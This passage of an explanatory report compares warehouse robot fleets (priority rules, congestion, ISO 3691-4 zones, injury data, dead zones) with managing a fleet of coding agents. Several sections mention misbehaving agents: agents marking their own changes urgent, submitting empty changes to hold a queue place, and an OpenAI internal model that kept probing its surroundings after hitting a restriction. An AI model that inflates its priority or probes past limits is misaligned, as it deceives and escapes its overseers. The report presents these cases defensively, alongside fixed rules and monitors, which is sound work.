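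Priority inheritance came to robotics from the scheduling of computer programs, so it suits software agents well. Suppose agent 7 has an urgent security fix and needs the test database. Agent 3 is holding it for a routine job while waiting for the pipeline behind six medium-rank changes. If the lock service temporarily raises agent 3 to agent 7's rank, agent 3 moves to the front of the queue and releases the database sooner. Otherwise, the security fix has to wait for all six changes. If agent 3 still can't finish soon, agent 7 can try something else, such as a spare copy of the database.

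### Learning who should go first

PIBT ranks robots only by waiting time, but a robot about to cause a jam may need to go first even if it has just arrived. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), Zheng, Ma and colleagues at MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company, trained a neural network to choose the order.

The network receives the robots' planned paths and ranks the robots by priority. A classical planner then finds a path for each robot in turn, avoiding the paths of those ranked above it. The system plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first five and plans again. In most tests, the network proposed five rankings each time and the software kept the one with the shortest paths, with a heavy penalty for each robot that the planner couldn't fit in. The network was trained in simulation, where it was penalised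 for long trips, congestion and failed plans, and it learned to give higher priority to robots in crowded areas.

Robots delivered about 25% more on average with the learned orders than with random orders given to the same planner. The gain ranged from 3%, with 80 robots on a fairly open floor modelled on an Amazon warehouse, to 80%, with 120 robots on a cramped floor modelled on Symbotic's when each version could try only one order.

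A random order is a weak baseline, and a warehouse would also choose the fleet size that suits its planner. Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods using the best fleet size and planning distance they had found for each. The learned method still came first, but its lead over the best alternative was about 6% on the Amazon-style floor and 4% on the Symbotic-style one. Even that lead could be valuable, as Zheng told MIT News in *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* that a gain of 2 or 3% can have a huge impact in a giant warehouse.

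All these results come from simulations with randomly assigned tasks and at most a couple of hundred robots. MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment" and reports that Symbotic funded the research.

### Why a fuller floor can deliver less

Zheng and colleagues' results also show what happens when a floor gets too full. The table gives total deliveries in 800 time steps on the Symbotic-style floor, calculated from their averages per robot.

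| Planner | 80 robots | 100 robots | 120 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned order | 1,470 | 1,538 | 1,357 |
| Random orders | 1,321 | 1,139 | 985 |
| WPPL, winner of a 2023 planning competition | 1,303 | 1,373 | 1,206 |
| Priority-based search | 1,666 | 1,404 | 211 |
| PIBT | 413 | 365 | 320 |

Every planner completed fewer total deliveries with 120 robots than with 100. Under the learned order, each robot averaged 15.38 deliveries in the fleet of 100 and 11.31 in the fleet of 120. The 20 extra robots therefore added about 226 deliveries, but the other 100 together made about 407 fewer.

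A waiting robot still takes up space, so one that stops at a busy crossing blocks the robot behind it, which then blocks another. The queue can reach back to an earlier crossing and stop robots that weren't going to use the first one. Detours add traffic elsewhere. Crowding also makes planning harder. Priority-based search, which tries alternative orders to find one that works, did best of all with 80 robots but couldn't finish within its one-second computing limit with 100 or more.

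The best number of robots depends on the floor. On the Amazon-style floor, which has far fewer obstacles, total deliveries under the learned order were still rising at 120 robots. Each warehouse has to find its own peak by measuring total deliveries, because the number of busy robots keeps rising after deliveries begin to fall.

Amazon's DeepFleet models are meant to predict jams, which could help fleet control prevent them. In the *DeepFleet* study, researchers trained four models on movement records from Amazon warehouses, then tested them on seven days of data from seven floors left out of the training. Each model predicted the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds. The best one predicted the share of travel time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots with an error of 3.4%. If the true share was 20%, for example, its prediction would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage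 points. The other three models had errors of 10%, 14% and 187%.

Those results are about prediction, and the study does not test whether DeepFleet makes robots faster. It lists routing and congestion forecasting as future uses. Amazon announced in 2025 that DeepFleet would improve its fleet's travel time by 10%, but it gave no method or baseline, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) called the figure an estimate. An undated AWS page repeats the figure without adding evidence.

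Cutting trip time by 10% would be a big achievement. If robots delay one another by 20 seconds on a 100-second trip, better traffic control would have to remove half of that delay.

### When everyone moves at once

A floor with plenty of room can still jam if many robots make the same choice at the same moment. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots blocking a pavement. Their operator, Coco, told ABC11 that a deployment error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Coco did not explain the error further, but robots with the same map and software could all choose the same detour, which would be sensible for any one of them if the others didn't choose it too.

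Software has a close equivalent called a retry storm. Suppose the example fleet's test database restarts, and all twenty agents lose their connections at once. Each waits 10 seconds and tries again. The database can handle five new connections a second. When it receives twenty at once, it splits its capacity among them, and all twenty attempts time out before any connection is complete. Ten seconds later the agents all try again and fail the same way, so none of them can use the database even though it is now working properly.

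Random delays spread these attempts out. If each agent waits a random time of up to 10 seconds, an average of two try each second, and the chance that more than five try in any given second is about 1%. Agents that still fail should double the range to 20 seconds, then 40, because they don't know how many others are waiting. Engineers commonly combine random and lengthening delays in this way.

Retries can also multiply across layers. If a tool tries each failed call three times, and the agent runs the failed tool three times, one task sends nine calls to a database that is already overloaded. It's safer to let only one layer retry and to limit how often it does.

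Random delays spread the load over time but don't reduce it. If agents need more from the database than it can supply, they will keep overloading it even with random delays. The fleet then needs an admission limit, which caps how many agents may use a resource or wait for it at once. Coco's station could have released its robots one at a time, and a warehouse can cap the number of robots in an aisle.

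### Queues close to capacity

It is tempting to set an admission limit at full capacity, so that no resource is ever idle. But delays become very long well before that point. Suppose the merge queue can handle 10 changes an hour, one at a time, and that arrivals and test times both vary at random. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory (Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed test times), the average delay, including the test itself, is

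delay in hours = 1 / (changes the queue can handle per hour − changes arriving per hour)

| Changes arriving per hour | Average delay | Average number of changes in the queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

The delay grows so fast because unused testing time can't be saved for later. If no changes arrive for 20 minutes and then five arrive together, those five still have to wait. At 9.5 changes an hour, there is very little spare time to clear the backlog.

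If each agent submits four changes in an eight-hour day, eighteen agents submit 9 changes an hour and nineteen submit 9.5. Adding the nineteenth agent doubles the average delay. With all twenty, arrivals equal capacity and the average delay grows without limit. These are long-run averages for a queue that never closes, so a queue that starts empty each morning would have shorter delays. More predictable test times would also shorten delays. If every test took exactly 6 minutes, the average delays at 9 and 9.5 changes an hour would fall to about 33 and 63 minutes.

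Rework can use up the remaining capacity. While a change waits, other changes merge ahead of it, and some of them will conflict with it. If one in ten trips through the queue fails and has to be repeated, 9 new changes an hour become 9 / 0.9 = 10 trips an hour, which is all the queue can handle. Longer queues then cause more conflicts, which lengthen the queue further. As on the overfull floor, adding agents can then reduce the number of merged changes.

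The engineers could cap the number of finished changes in the queue at, say, six. When the queue is full, agents don't start new tasks. Requests still wait, but at the start of the process instead of the end. A request that nobody has started can't conflict with anything or go out of date, and the engineers can still easily change its priority.

### What happens when more agents share a task

So far, each agent has had its own task, but companies also put several agents on one task. The best evidence on this comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams had up to four agents and got the same total computing budget as a single agent.

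| Type of task | Change in average score, team compared with one agent |
| --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% to −2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | −70% to −39% |

The overall average was −0.3%, which combines large gains and large losses. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the game, an agent crafts an item from a recipe, and each step depends on the one before. Teams divided this task into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only crafting was real work. They then used much of their budget on messages.

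Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If this holds for newer models, which succeed much more often, fewer tasks will benefit from a team. But their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide. The software engineering figures come from 20 tasks per set-up, too few to tell whether a 2% loss is real.

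The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they leave each agent in a team with less computing. A company that adds an agent usually pays for more computing, so it could get better results than these, at a higher price.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger groups, from one agent to 32, on building web applications. The amount of text processed per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call eight the most efficient size, but a manager should be careful with that result. The total amount of text rose with every increase in group size, so one agent working alone processed the least. An agent in a group may also process less text simply because it has less to do. The measure doesn't account for the application's quality or the time taken to build it.

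The example fleet works on many separate tasks in a live repository, which neither study tested. Cursor's experiments come closer, and their output depended heavily on how the agents shared the work. The engineers would have to find their own limit. They could add two agents at a time, count the changes that merge and stay merged each week, and stop when that number levels off. They should keep the mix of tasks similar from week to week so that they don't mistake the effect of easier tasks for the effect of more agents.

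### Who may call a task urgent

In a warehouse, fleet control ranks each robot using facts it can check, such as how long the robot has waited, and the robot cannot argue for a higher rank. Software agents, however, write their own descriptions of their work, and an agent that has read "this is very important" in its instructions may well mark its change as urgent without intending to deceive anybody.

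Agents that exaggerate how urgent their changes are hurt the agents that don't. Suppose 9 changes an hour arrive at the merge queue, and the queue always takes urgent changes first but doesn't interrupt a test that has begun. Under the same assumptions as before, the average delays are as follows.

| Share of changes marked urgent | Delay for urgent changes | Delay for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
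| 10% | 12 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 90% | 34 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 100% | 1 hour | (none left) |

When a tenth of the changes are labeled urgent, each of them waits almost an hour less, and each of the others waits about 5 minutes more. When 90% are labeled urgent, the few agents that still accurately label their work as not urgent wait almost five hours. When every change is labeled urgent, the label has no effect, and a real emergency waits an hour like everything else.

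The simplest remedy is to let the engineer who files a request set its urgency, and have the queue reject any change to that setting from an agent's login. People exaggerate urgency too, so each engineer might get four urgent requests a day, which would limit urgent work to 10% of the fleet's eighty changes.

Agents still need a way to report an emergency they discover, such as a fault that is charging customers twice. An agent could report the fault and cite the evidence, and a separate program could check the payment records before raising the fault's priority. If no program can check the claim, it should go to an engineer.

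A rank that rises with waiting time is harder for an agent to exaggerate, because the queue records the waiting time. But an agent could still submit an empty change early to hold a place and fill it in later. The queue can prevent this by resetting a change's waiting time whenever its content is edited.

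## Working in the same space as people

Fleet control can rank robots and space them out because it tracks their positions. People on the floor don't report their positions, and they may step out from behind a shelf at any moment. The main international safety standard for driverless workplace vehicles, ISO 3691-4, addresses this by setting conditions on who may enter each part of the floor and by requiring vehicles to detect people and stop for them.

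### Dividing the floor

ISO (2023) defines the zones of a site by what a person might meet there and who may go in.

| Zone | Where it is | Who may enter | What protects people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating zone | Any defined area in which a vehicle operates | People who work there | The vehicle detects anyone in its path |
| Operating hazard zone | A part of the operating zone with a hazard to people, such as a loading point or a low clearance | People who work there | Detection, plus measures against that hazard |
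| Restricted zone | An enclosed area | Authorised people, trained on its hazards | A barrier keeps everyone else out |
| Confined zone | An enclosed area | Nobody in normal operation | A barrier keeps people away from the vehicles |

The site has to prepare the floor as well as buy a safe vehicle, because a vehicle that stops reliably in a wide aisle could still trap someone against a rack in a narrow one. The standard does not cover the extra hazards of vehicles meant for public places, so pavement delivery robots such as Coco's need other rules.

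Amazon's fenced robot floors resemble restricted zones. Fortune (2019) described a technician who goes in to pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam. She wears a belt that makes the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change routes, so a protected area moves with her.

In the example fleet, the main things to protect are customers' money and data and the engineers' work. The closest equivalent of a confined zone is a disposable copy of the code and database, filled with invented customer records. An agent can try any command there without approval, because nobody depends on the contents. The shared repository is an operating zone, where agents and engineers both work and every change needs a check. Some areas, including the payment records, the backups and the settings that control the agents' own permissions, should be closed to agents altogether, like a walkway that no vehicle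 may enter.

The barrier has to work by denying the agent access, and it needs checking for gaps. If the disposable copy still contains the password for the live payment system, an agent could charge real customers while running what it assumes is a test.

### Speed, detection range and braking

Where people and vehicles mix, a vehicle must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect someone. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards body, lists what the manufacturer has to take into account, including speed, friction, slope and load. The distance has two parts, because the vehicle keeps its full speed until the brakes engage:

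stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle moving at 2 metres a second needs 2.6 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.6 metres before it brakes and 2 metres while braking.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
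| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 4.5 m | 5.4 m |

A scanner that detects people 3 metres away would be good enough at 2 metres a second but not at 3. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 4.6 metres to stop even from 2 metres a second. Stronger brakes would help, but a sudden stop can throw off the load, and the standard also requires the load to stay in place during a protective stop (an automatic halt set off by a sensor).

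A long detection range doesn't help at a blind corner, where a worker may step out 1.5 metres ahead of a vehicle. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second would still be moving at about 1.5 metres a second when it reached the worker. To stop in time, it would have to approach the corner at about 1.4 metres a second. Higher speeds are easier to justify where few people go. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, reports in *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) that the standard allows them in restricted zones only after a detailed hazard analysis and extra protective measures.

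Engineers can make a similar calculation for an agent. Suppose agent 12 is converting ten records a second and deleting accented letters by mistake. If a monitoring program takes 20 seconds to notice and cutting off the agent's database access takes another 10, the agent will have damaged 300 records. If the engineers could repair only 100 by hand, they would need to slow the agent to about three records a second or use a faster monitor. Even a fast stop is too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer, so the check has to come before the action.

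### Keeping person detection separate from route planning

A route planner might misclassify a kneeling worker as a box and plan a tight path past them. If the same software also controls braking, that one error both sends the vehicle towards the worker and keeps it from stopping. A separate detection system with its own link to the brakes can still stop the vehicle. Separation also makes testing easier, because engineers can update the planner often without changing the part that protects people.

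This division has become more important as makers put AI into navigation. In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Michael Bearman argued that AI should not decide whether a robot stops for a worker. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, a maker of warehouse vehicles, according to MarketScale. He reasons that nobody fully understands how an AI system will behave in every situation, whereas a safety function must behave predictably even when something fails. Engineers rate this reliability as a "performance level". Bearman says a high rating requires the safety system to work whether or not the AI has interpreted its surroundings correctly.

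Blaxtair's *ISO 21815-4 Compliance* (2026), however, argues that traditional detection is no longer sufficient around earth-moving machines, which can swing round and hit someone beside them. Blaxtair favours AI that classifies the objects it detects. The company sells such systems, and building sites differ from warehouses, but the weakness it describes is real, because a scanner that only measures distance can't tell a person from a pallet.

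Both sides could accept an AI detector that can order extra stops but can't cancel a stop ordered by the simple scanner. Its false alarms would waste time, but its misses would leave workers no less protected than before. The two sides disagree about whether AI should be allowed to cancel a stop, for example so that a vehicle needn't halt for every pallet. Bearman has the better case on this point until somebody can show how often the AI would wrongly cancel a stop for a person.

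Even a perfect person detector would not prevent every injury. Bearman describes a 2018 accident in which a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital. Detecting people in the robot's path would not have helped. Bearman proposes assessing the risks at each site before installation, which a US standard now requires the companies that run the robots to do.

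For the example fleet, the equivalent of the simple scanner is a small program between the agents and the database. It might limit deletions to a total of 50 customer records an hour, whatever reason an agent gives. A limit on each request would not be enough, since an agent could delete 5,000 records in batches of 50. Agents must not be able to edit the rule.

A second AI model could inspect each command and block suspicious ones, but it shouldn't be able to approve what the fixed rule forbids. It should be a different model from the one the agents use, since copies tend to share mistakes. The rule alone will still let an agent delete 49 records that it should have kept.

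### What injury records show

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers filed with OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2015 to 2022.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, and fractures to the head and torso |
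| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures to the legs and feet |

Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. This gives Blaxtair's side some support, because a system that reliably detects a standing adult may still miss a foot.

The twenty-three accidents reported in eight years don't show how safe mobile robots are. The reports don't include how many robots were running or for how many hours, so an accident rate can't be calculated from them. They also leave out milder injuries. Robot accidents are hard to find because injury records have no standard code for them, as the US research institute NIOSH told Claims Journal (2019).

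Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, made up for the missing code by searching claim descriptions for words such as "robot" and "AGV" and then reading the results. They confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims. About 85% involved no more than seven days off work, so a database of severe injuries would miss most of them. Mobile robots accounted for only 5.9% of the claims.

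That small share is weak evidence about warehouses, because three-quarters of the claims came from manufacturing and only four came from the sector that includes transport and warehousing. The descriptions also lacked detail, and in 55% of cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the robot had been in a cage. Claims fell by about half over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may be part of the reason, but their data can't establish the cause.

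A team running an agent fleet can avoid these gaps by keeping better records from the start. Each incident report should include the agent's login, its permissions, which check, if any, caught the problem, and whether an engineer was working on the same system. The team also needs to log total hours of agent work to distinguish five incidents in 100 hours from five in 10,000.

### A second vehicle during a repair

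On 12 June 2021, an employee in Grandview, Missouri, was working on a stalled automated guided vehicle (AGV) when a second AGV hit the employee's right leg and broke the shinbone, according to the injury report in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* appears to describe the same accident and adds that the second AGV's forks hit the employee.

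Neither account explains why the second vehicle didn't stop. Fleet control may have reserved only the floor under the stalled vehicle, while the worker was standing next to it. Injury codes can also make such accidents hard to find. The report classifies this one as a strike by rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle", so a search for powered-vehicle accidents would miss it.

ISO 3691-4 provides for a maintenance mode that lets a worker operate a vehicle's functions by hand. But putting one vehicle into this mode doesn't necessarily stop the traffic around it. The vehicle under repair can be dangerous too. Suresh and colleagues describe a worker who reached under an AGV for a safety switch when the wheel moved and ran over his hand. The safety library eLCOSH reports that in a 2015 death in Washington State, a vehicle reset itself once the obstacle was gone. A safe repair therefore requires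 someone to immobilise the vehicle and close the floor around it.

The same thing can go wrong in the example fleet. An engineer blocks agent 12 after its faulty conversion and starts repairing the customer table. Agent 7, which nobody has blocked, begins a test run and writes invoices from half-repaired records. A maintenance mode should therefore apply to the database rather than to one agent. The lease service would refuse every agent, including helpers, and the pipeline would hold any job that uses the database. Agents already using the database should reach a safe state before the engineer begins repairs.

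Unlike an agent's lease, the engineer's claim on the database shouldn't expire automatically. A repair can take longer than planned, and an expired claim would let twenty agents back in halfway through. If the engineer forgets to reopen the database, the fleet loses time until somebody notices.

### Work pace in Amazon's warehouses

Robots can also injure people without touching them, by changing the work left for people to do. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) used data from 141 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. They found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, which kept someone off work, but 77% more non-severe injuries, which were often sprains and strains.

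Whether total injuries rise depends on the starting mix of severe and milder injuries. If a warehouse without robots has three of each per 100 workers each year, these changes would lower severe injuries to 1.8 and raise milder ones to 5.3, so the total would rise from 6 to 7.1. If it starts with four severe and two milder injuries, the total would barely change.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in milder injuries to a faster pace of work. The increase was sharp at peak times such as Amazon's Prime Day sale, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses found the job less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere. Carrier Management (2020) cites a larger gap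 reported by the investigative newsroom Reveal, with about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. The robots had removed the walking, leaving pickers to repeat the same few movements.

Reveal's injury figures seem to contradict the study by Burtch and colleagues. Engadget reported that Reveal had found serious injuries to be 50% more common in Amazon's robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019. But Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or restricted duties, while Burtch and colleagues classed injuries without time off as non-severe, even if the worker had to move to lighter duties. The different definitions may explain much of the disagreement.

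In *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (December 2024), the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee blamed the pace of work for injuries across Amazon's warehouses, with or without robots. They reported that the warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described two internal Amazon projects. Project Soteria found lower injury risks when Amazon paused discipline for slow work and gave workers more time off. Project Elderwand calculated how many times a picker could repeat the same tasks in a shift before the risk of back injury increased. According to the staff, Amazon rejected changes based on both projects because it worried about productivity and customers.

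Amazon replied that its economists had found Soteria's analysis flawed and that a trial linked to Elderwand had shown no benefit. It also said that its recordable injury rate fell 28% and its lost-time injury rate fell 75% between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries got faster.

Those figures don't settle the dispute. Amazon attributes faster delivery to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people work, and the trend can't show whether faster picking causes injuries. Lost-time injuries fell much more than total injuries, so milder injuries now make up a larger share. Burtch and colleagues found the same pattern in robotic warehouses.

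Amazon has a better argument in a Washington State case, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. The decision doesn't rule out a link between pace and injury. Burtch and colleagues provide the best evidence of such a link in robotic warehouses, although the robotic sites may differ from the others in ways their comparison missed.

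### The load on people who review code

The engineers in the example fleet are in a similar position to the pickers. Agents now do most of the writing, so the engineers are left reading one finished change after another.

Measurements from companies suggest this load is growing quickly. In June 2025, the analytics firm Faros AI found that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests (changes submitted for review), while review time rose by 91%, according to Dubach. Nijat's *PR Review Time Is Up 441%* summarises a 2026 industry report on 22,000 developers. The median time pull requests spent in review had risen by 441%, and pull requests were 51% larger. Much of that time may be waiting, so reviewers aren't necessarily doing five times as much work. The same report found 31% more pull requests merging without review, but if that is a count rather than a share, part of the rise may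 reflect the larger number of pull requests.

Studies of individual pull requests are more encouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' changes merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's changes. Agents' changes also merged faster than people's in every month studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests this may be because agents' changes are smaller in scope.

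A change can be merged quickly without anyone reading it carefully, and the reviewer may not be a person. More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involves an agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. When people review AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code, according to research on 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

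The average also hides large differences between pull requests. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests tend either to merge at once or to go through repeated revisions and fail. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests and reports that 82.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex merged, compared with 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Half of Codex's pull requests got a decision in under an hour, but the mean was about 19 hours, so a manager who plans for the typical pull request will underestimate the time that difficult ones take.

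Rejected changes also take up review time. Larridin reports that the software company LinearB found that 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those written by hand. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found an overall merge rate of 71.5% for AI-generated pull requests. Different agents, tasks and time limits could explain the gap between the two AI figures, so a team should measure its own merge rate before deciding how many agents its reviewers can support.

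At ten minutes a review, each engineer already spends 6 hours 40 minutes on the example fleet's eighty daily changes. If 11.8% more rounds meant 11.8% more time, that would rise to almost 7 hours 30 minutes. If each engineer can review carefully for three hours a day, together they can handle 36 changes, the output of nine agents. The other eleven agents could work in disposable copies, searching for bugs or testing alternative designs for example, as long as they don't add to the review queue.

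Clearer descriptions of each change may help a little. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) finds that reviewers respond sooner and finish faster when an agent's description is well structured. This is a correlation, and simpler changes may be both easier to describe and quicker to review. A second AI model could find routine faults before a person starts reading, but the engineers would still have to check whether relying on it was making them less careful.

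Counting merged changes won't show whether reviewers are tired, just as counting lost workdays misses many strains among warehouse workers. The engineers could test themselves by adding a few known faults to the review queue each week, with those changes blocked from merging. If they catch nine out of ten in the morning but only six late in the afternoon, they should stop reviewing earlier in the day and have the agents submit fewer changes.

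## Stopping, isolating and restarting a fleet

Tired reviewers will let some faults through, so a fleet also needs a way to stop when something goes wrong. Warehouse machines have two kinds of stop, which look the same to a bystander. After a protective stop, the machine may resume by itself once its sensor no longer detects anything. An emergency stop lasts until a person deliberately resets the machine.

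### A forklift that restarted by itself

In December 2015, a driverless forklift crushed and killed a dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State. When the plant's forklifts detected an obstacle, they stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle. According to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, the manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing the obstacle. Otherwise, the forklift resumed its job as soon as the obstacle was gone.

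Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and employees said these strips frequently set off the alarm. State investigators believe the coordinator went to pull one away without triggering the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered. After he removed the plastic, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

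Automatic restarts are sensible for most protective stops. If a hundred vehicles each stop twenty times an hour for people crossing an aisle, manual restarts would require 2,000 resets an hour. Automatic restarts become dangerous when somebody has to touch the machine to clear the stop. The investigators recommended adding the manufacturer's rules to the plant's written procedures, training workers and making spot checks. These measures depend on workers taking an extra step every time they respond to a frequent and usually harmless alarm. A forklift that needed a manual reset after any stop with its forks raised would probably have protected the coordinator even if he forgot that step.

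*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar accident with a remote-controlled demolition machine. The operator was moving its power cable when the controller on his waist bumped against the machine. The machine, which was not in emergency stop mode, moved and pinned him against a wall.

A software agent that keeps retrying after an error is in a protective stop. Suppose agent 12 in the example fleet tries to delete an old table of invoices. The database blocks the deletion because the refunds table still refers to the invoices table, and the agent tries again every minute. An engineer who doesn't know the agent is waiting takes the reference for clutter and removes it, and within a minute the agent deletes the old invoices.

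Agents can safely resume by themselves after errors that clear without anyone's help, such as a timeout or an hourly request limit, provided they first check that nothing relevant has changed. If a database refuses an action because of a rule or a missing permission, the agent should not retry it until a person tells it to. When engineers put a database into maintenance mode, they should also cancel any retries waiting for it.

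Denying a capable agent's request may not be enough to stop it. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that an internal model built for long tasks kept probing its surroundings after it hit a restriction, whereas earlier systems tended to stop.

### Closing off part of the floor

Safety standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck. In practice, a fallen object or one faulty robot can halt the whole fleet, as *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) points out. The paper proposes closing only the affected area, which it calls a dead zone.

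A dead zone is a rectangle of floor cells that fleet control closes. A robot inside must stay there even if it seems to be working, because nobody knows yet what went wrong and the robot may be out of control. Robots whose routes don't cross the zone carry on. Ogorelysheva and colleagues define two strategies for robots outside the zone whose routes cross it.

With basic handling, a robot whose route crosses the zone drives on as planned, enters the zone and stops there. This sends more robots towards the trouble, but robots outside the zone never leave their planned routes, so the original plan still prevents collisions everywhere except inside the zone.

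With escaping, the robot drives anticlockwise around the zone on the ring of cells that borders it, then rejoins its old route. It may now be early or late, so it could hit a robot that is on time. To rule this out, the planner has to keep all robots a minimum distance apart from the start:

minimum distance = 2 × (number of cells in the ring) + 1

A one-cell zone has a ring of 8 cells around it, and an escaping robot is never more than 8 cells from its planned position. Two robots can therefore end up at most 16 cells closer together than planned, so a planned distance of 17 cells still keeps them apart. The same limit means that no escaping robot arrives more than 8 time steps late. If a detour would exceed this limit, the robot enters the zone and stops instead.

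The proof also assumes that all robots move at the same speed, never wait on the ring and receive orders without delay. It allows only one zone at a time, which must be no larger than a size given to the planner in advance and far enough from the walls for robots to drive all the way round it.

Ogorelysheva and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times on a simulated floor of 50 by 50 cells. Each run lasted 1,000 time steps, and the zone appeared between steps 166 and 333. The table gives approximate results for 15 robots.

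| Response | Minimum distance, one-cell zone | Jobs finished, one-cell zone | Jobs finished, 3 × 3 zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the whole fleet | No extra distance | 50 | 50 |
| Enter the zone and stop | No extra distance | 210 | 210 |
| Escape, with the proven distance | 17 cells | 74 | 38 |
| Escape, with about half that distance | 9 cells | 120 | 75 |
| Escape, with about a quarter | 4 cells | 160 | 125 |

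Basic handling lost one or two robots per run and finished nearly as many jobs as a fleet with no dead zone. Escaping lost at most the one robot already inside the zone. But escaping requires robots to stay 17 cells apart at all times in case a zone appears, so only five or six of the fifteen could be on the floor at once. A warehouse that stopped everything in an emergency would have to stand still about two-thirds of the time to do as badly. Escaping with the proven distance therefore makes sense mainly where a lost robot is very hard to replace, such as the remote sites Ogorelysheva and colleagues have in mind.

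Shorter distances recovered much of the output. At a distance of 4 cells, robots collided in 3% of the runs with 25 robots. At 9 cells they never collided, but nobody has proved that collisions are impossible at that distance.

The comparison puts the full stop at a disadvantage because the simulated fleet never restarts after one. A ten-minute stop would be far less disruptive. The study also covers only zones smaller than 1% of the floor, and it has no method for reopening a zone or returning the trapped robots to service. It leaves people, forklifts, narrow corridors and simultaneous zones for later work.

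In the example fleet, the engineers could close the customer table in this way after agent 12 has stripped the accented letters from customers' names. Agents that need the table would stop when they reach it, and the others would carry on. Agents can escape a closure much more easily than robots can, because an agent can switch to a clean copy of the table without blocking other agents.

But bad data can spread beyond the table. If agent 3 read the damaged names before the engineers closed the table, and then copied them into a mailing list, the mailing list belongs in the zone too, and so do agent 3's unmerged changes. To decide what the zone should include, the engineers need a log of every agent that has read the table since the fault began. Without one, they would have to close everything those agents might have touched.

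### Two fires on Ocado's grids

A dead zone on a warehouse floor works only if the problem stays inside it. A fire can spread beyond it, and Ocado has had two serious fires in its robot warehouses.

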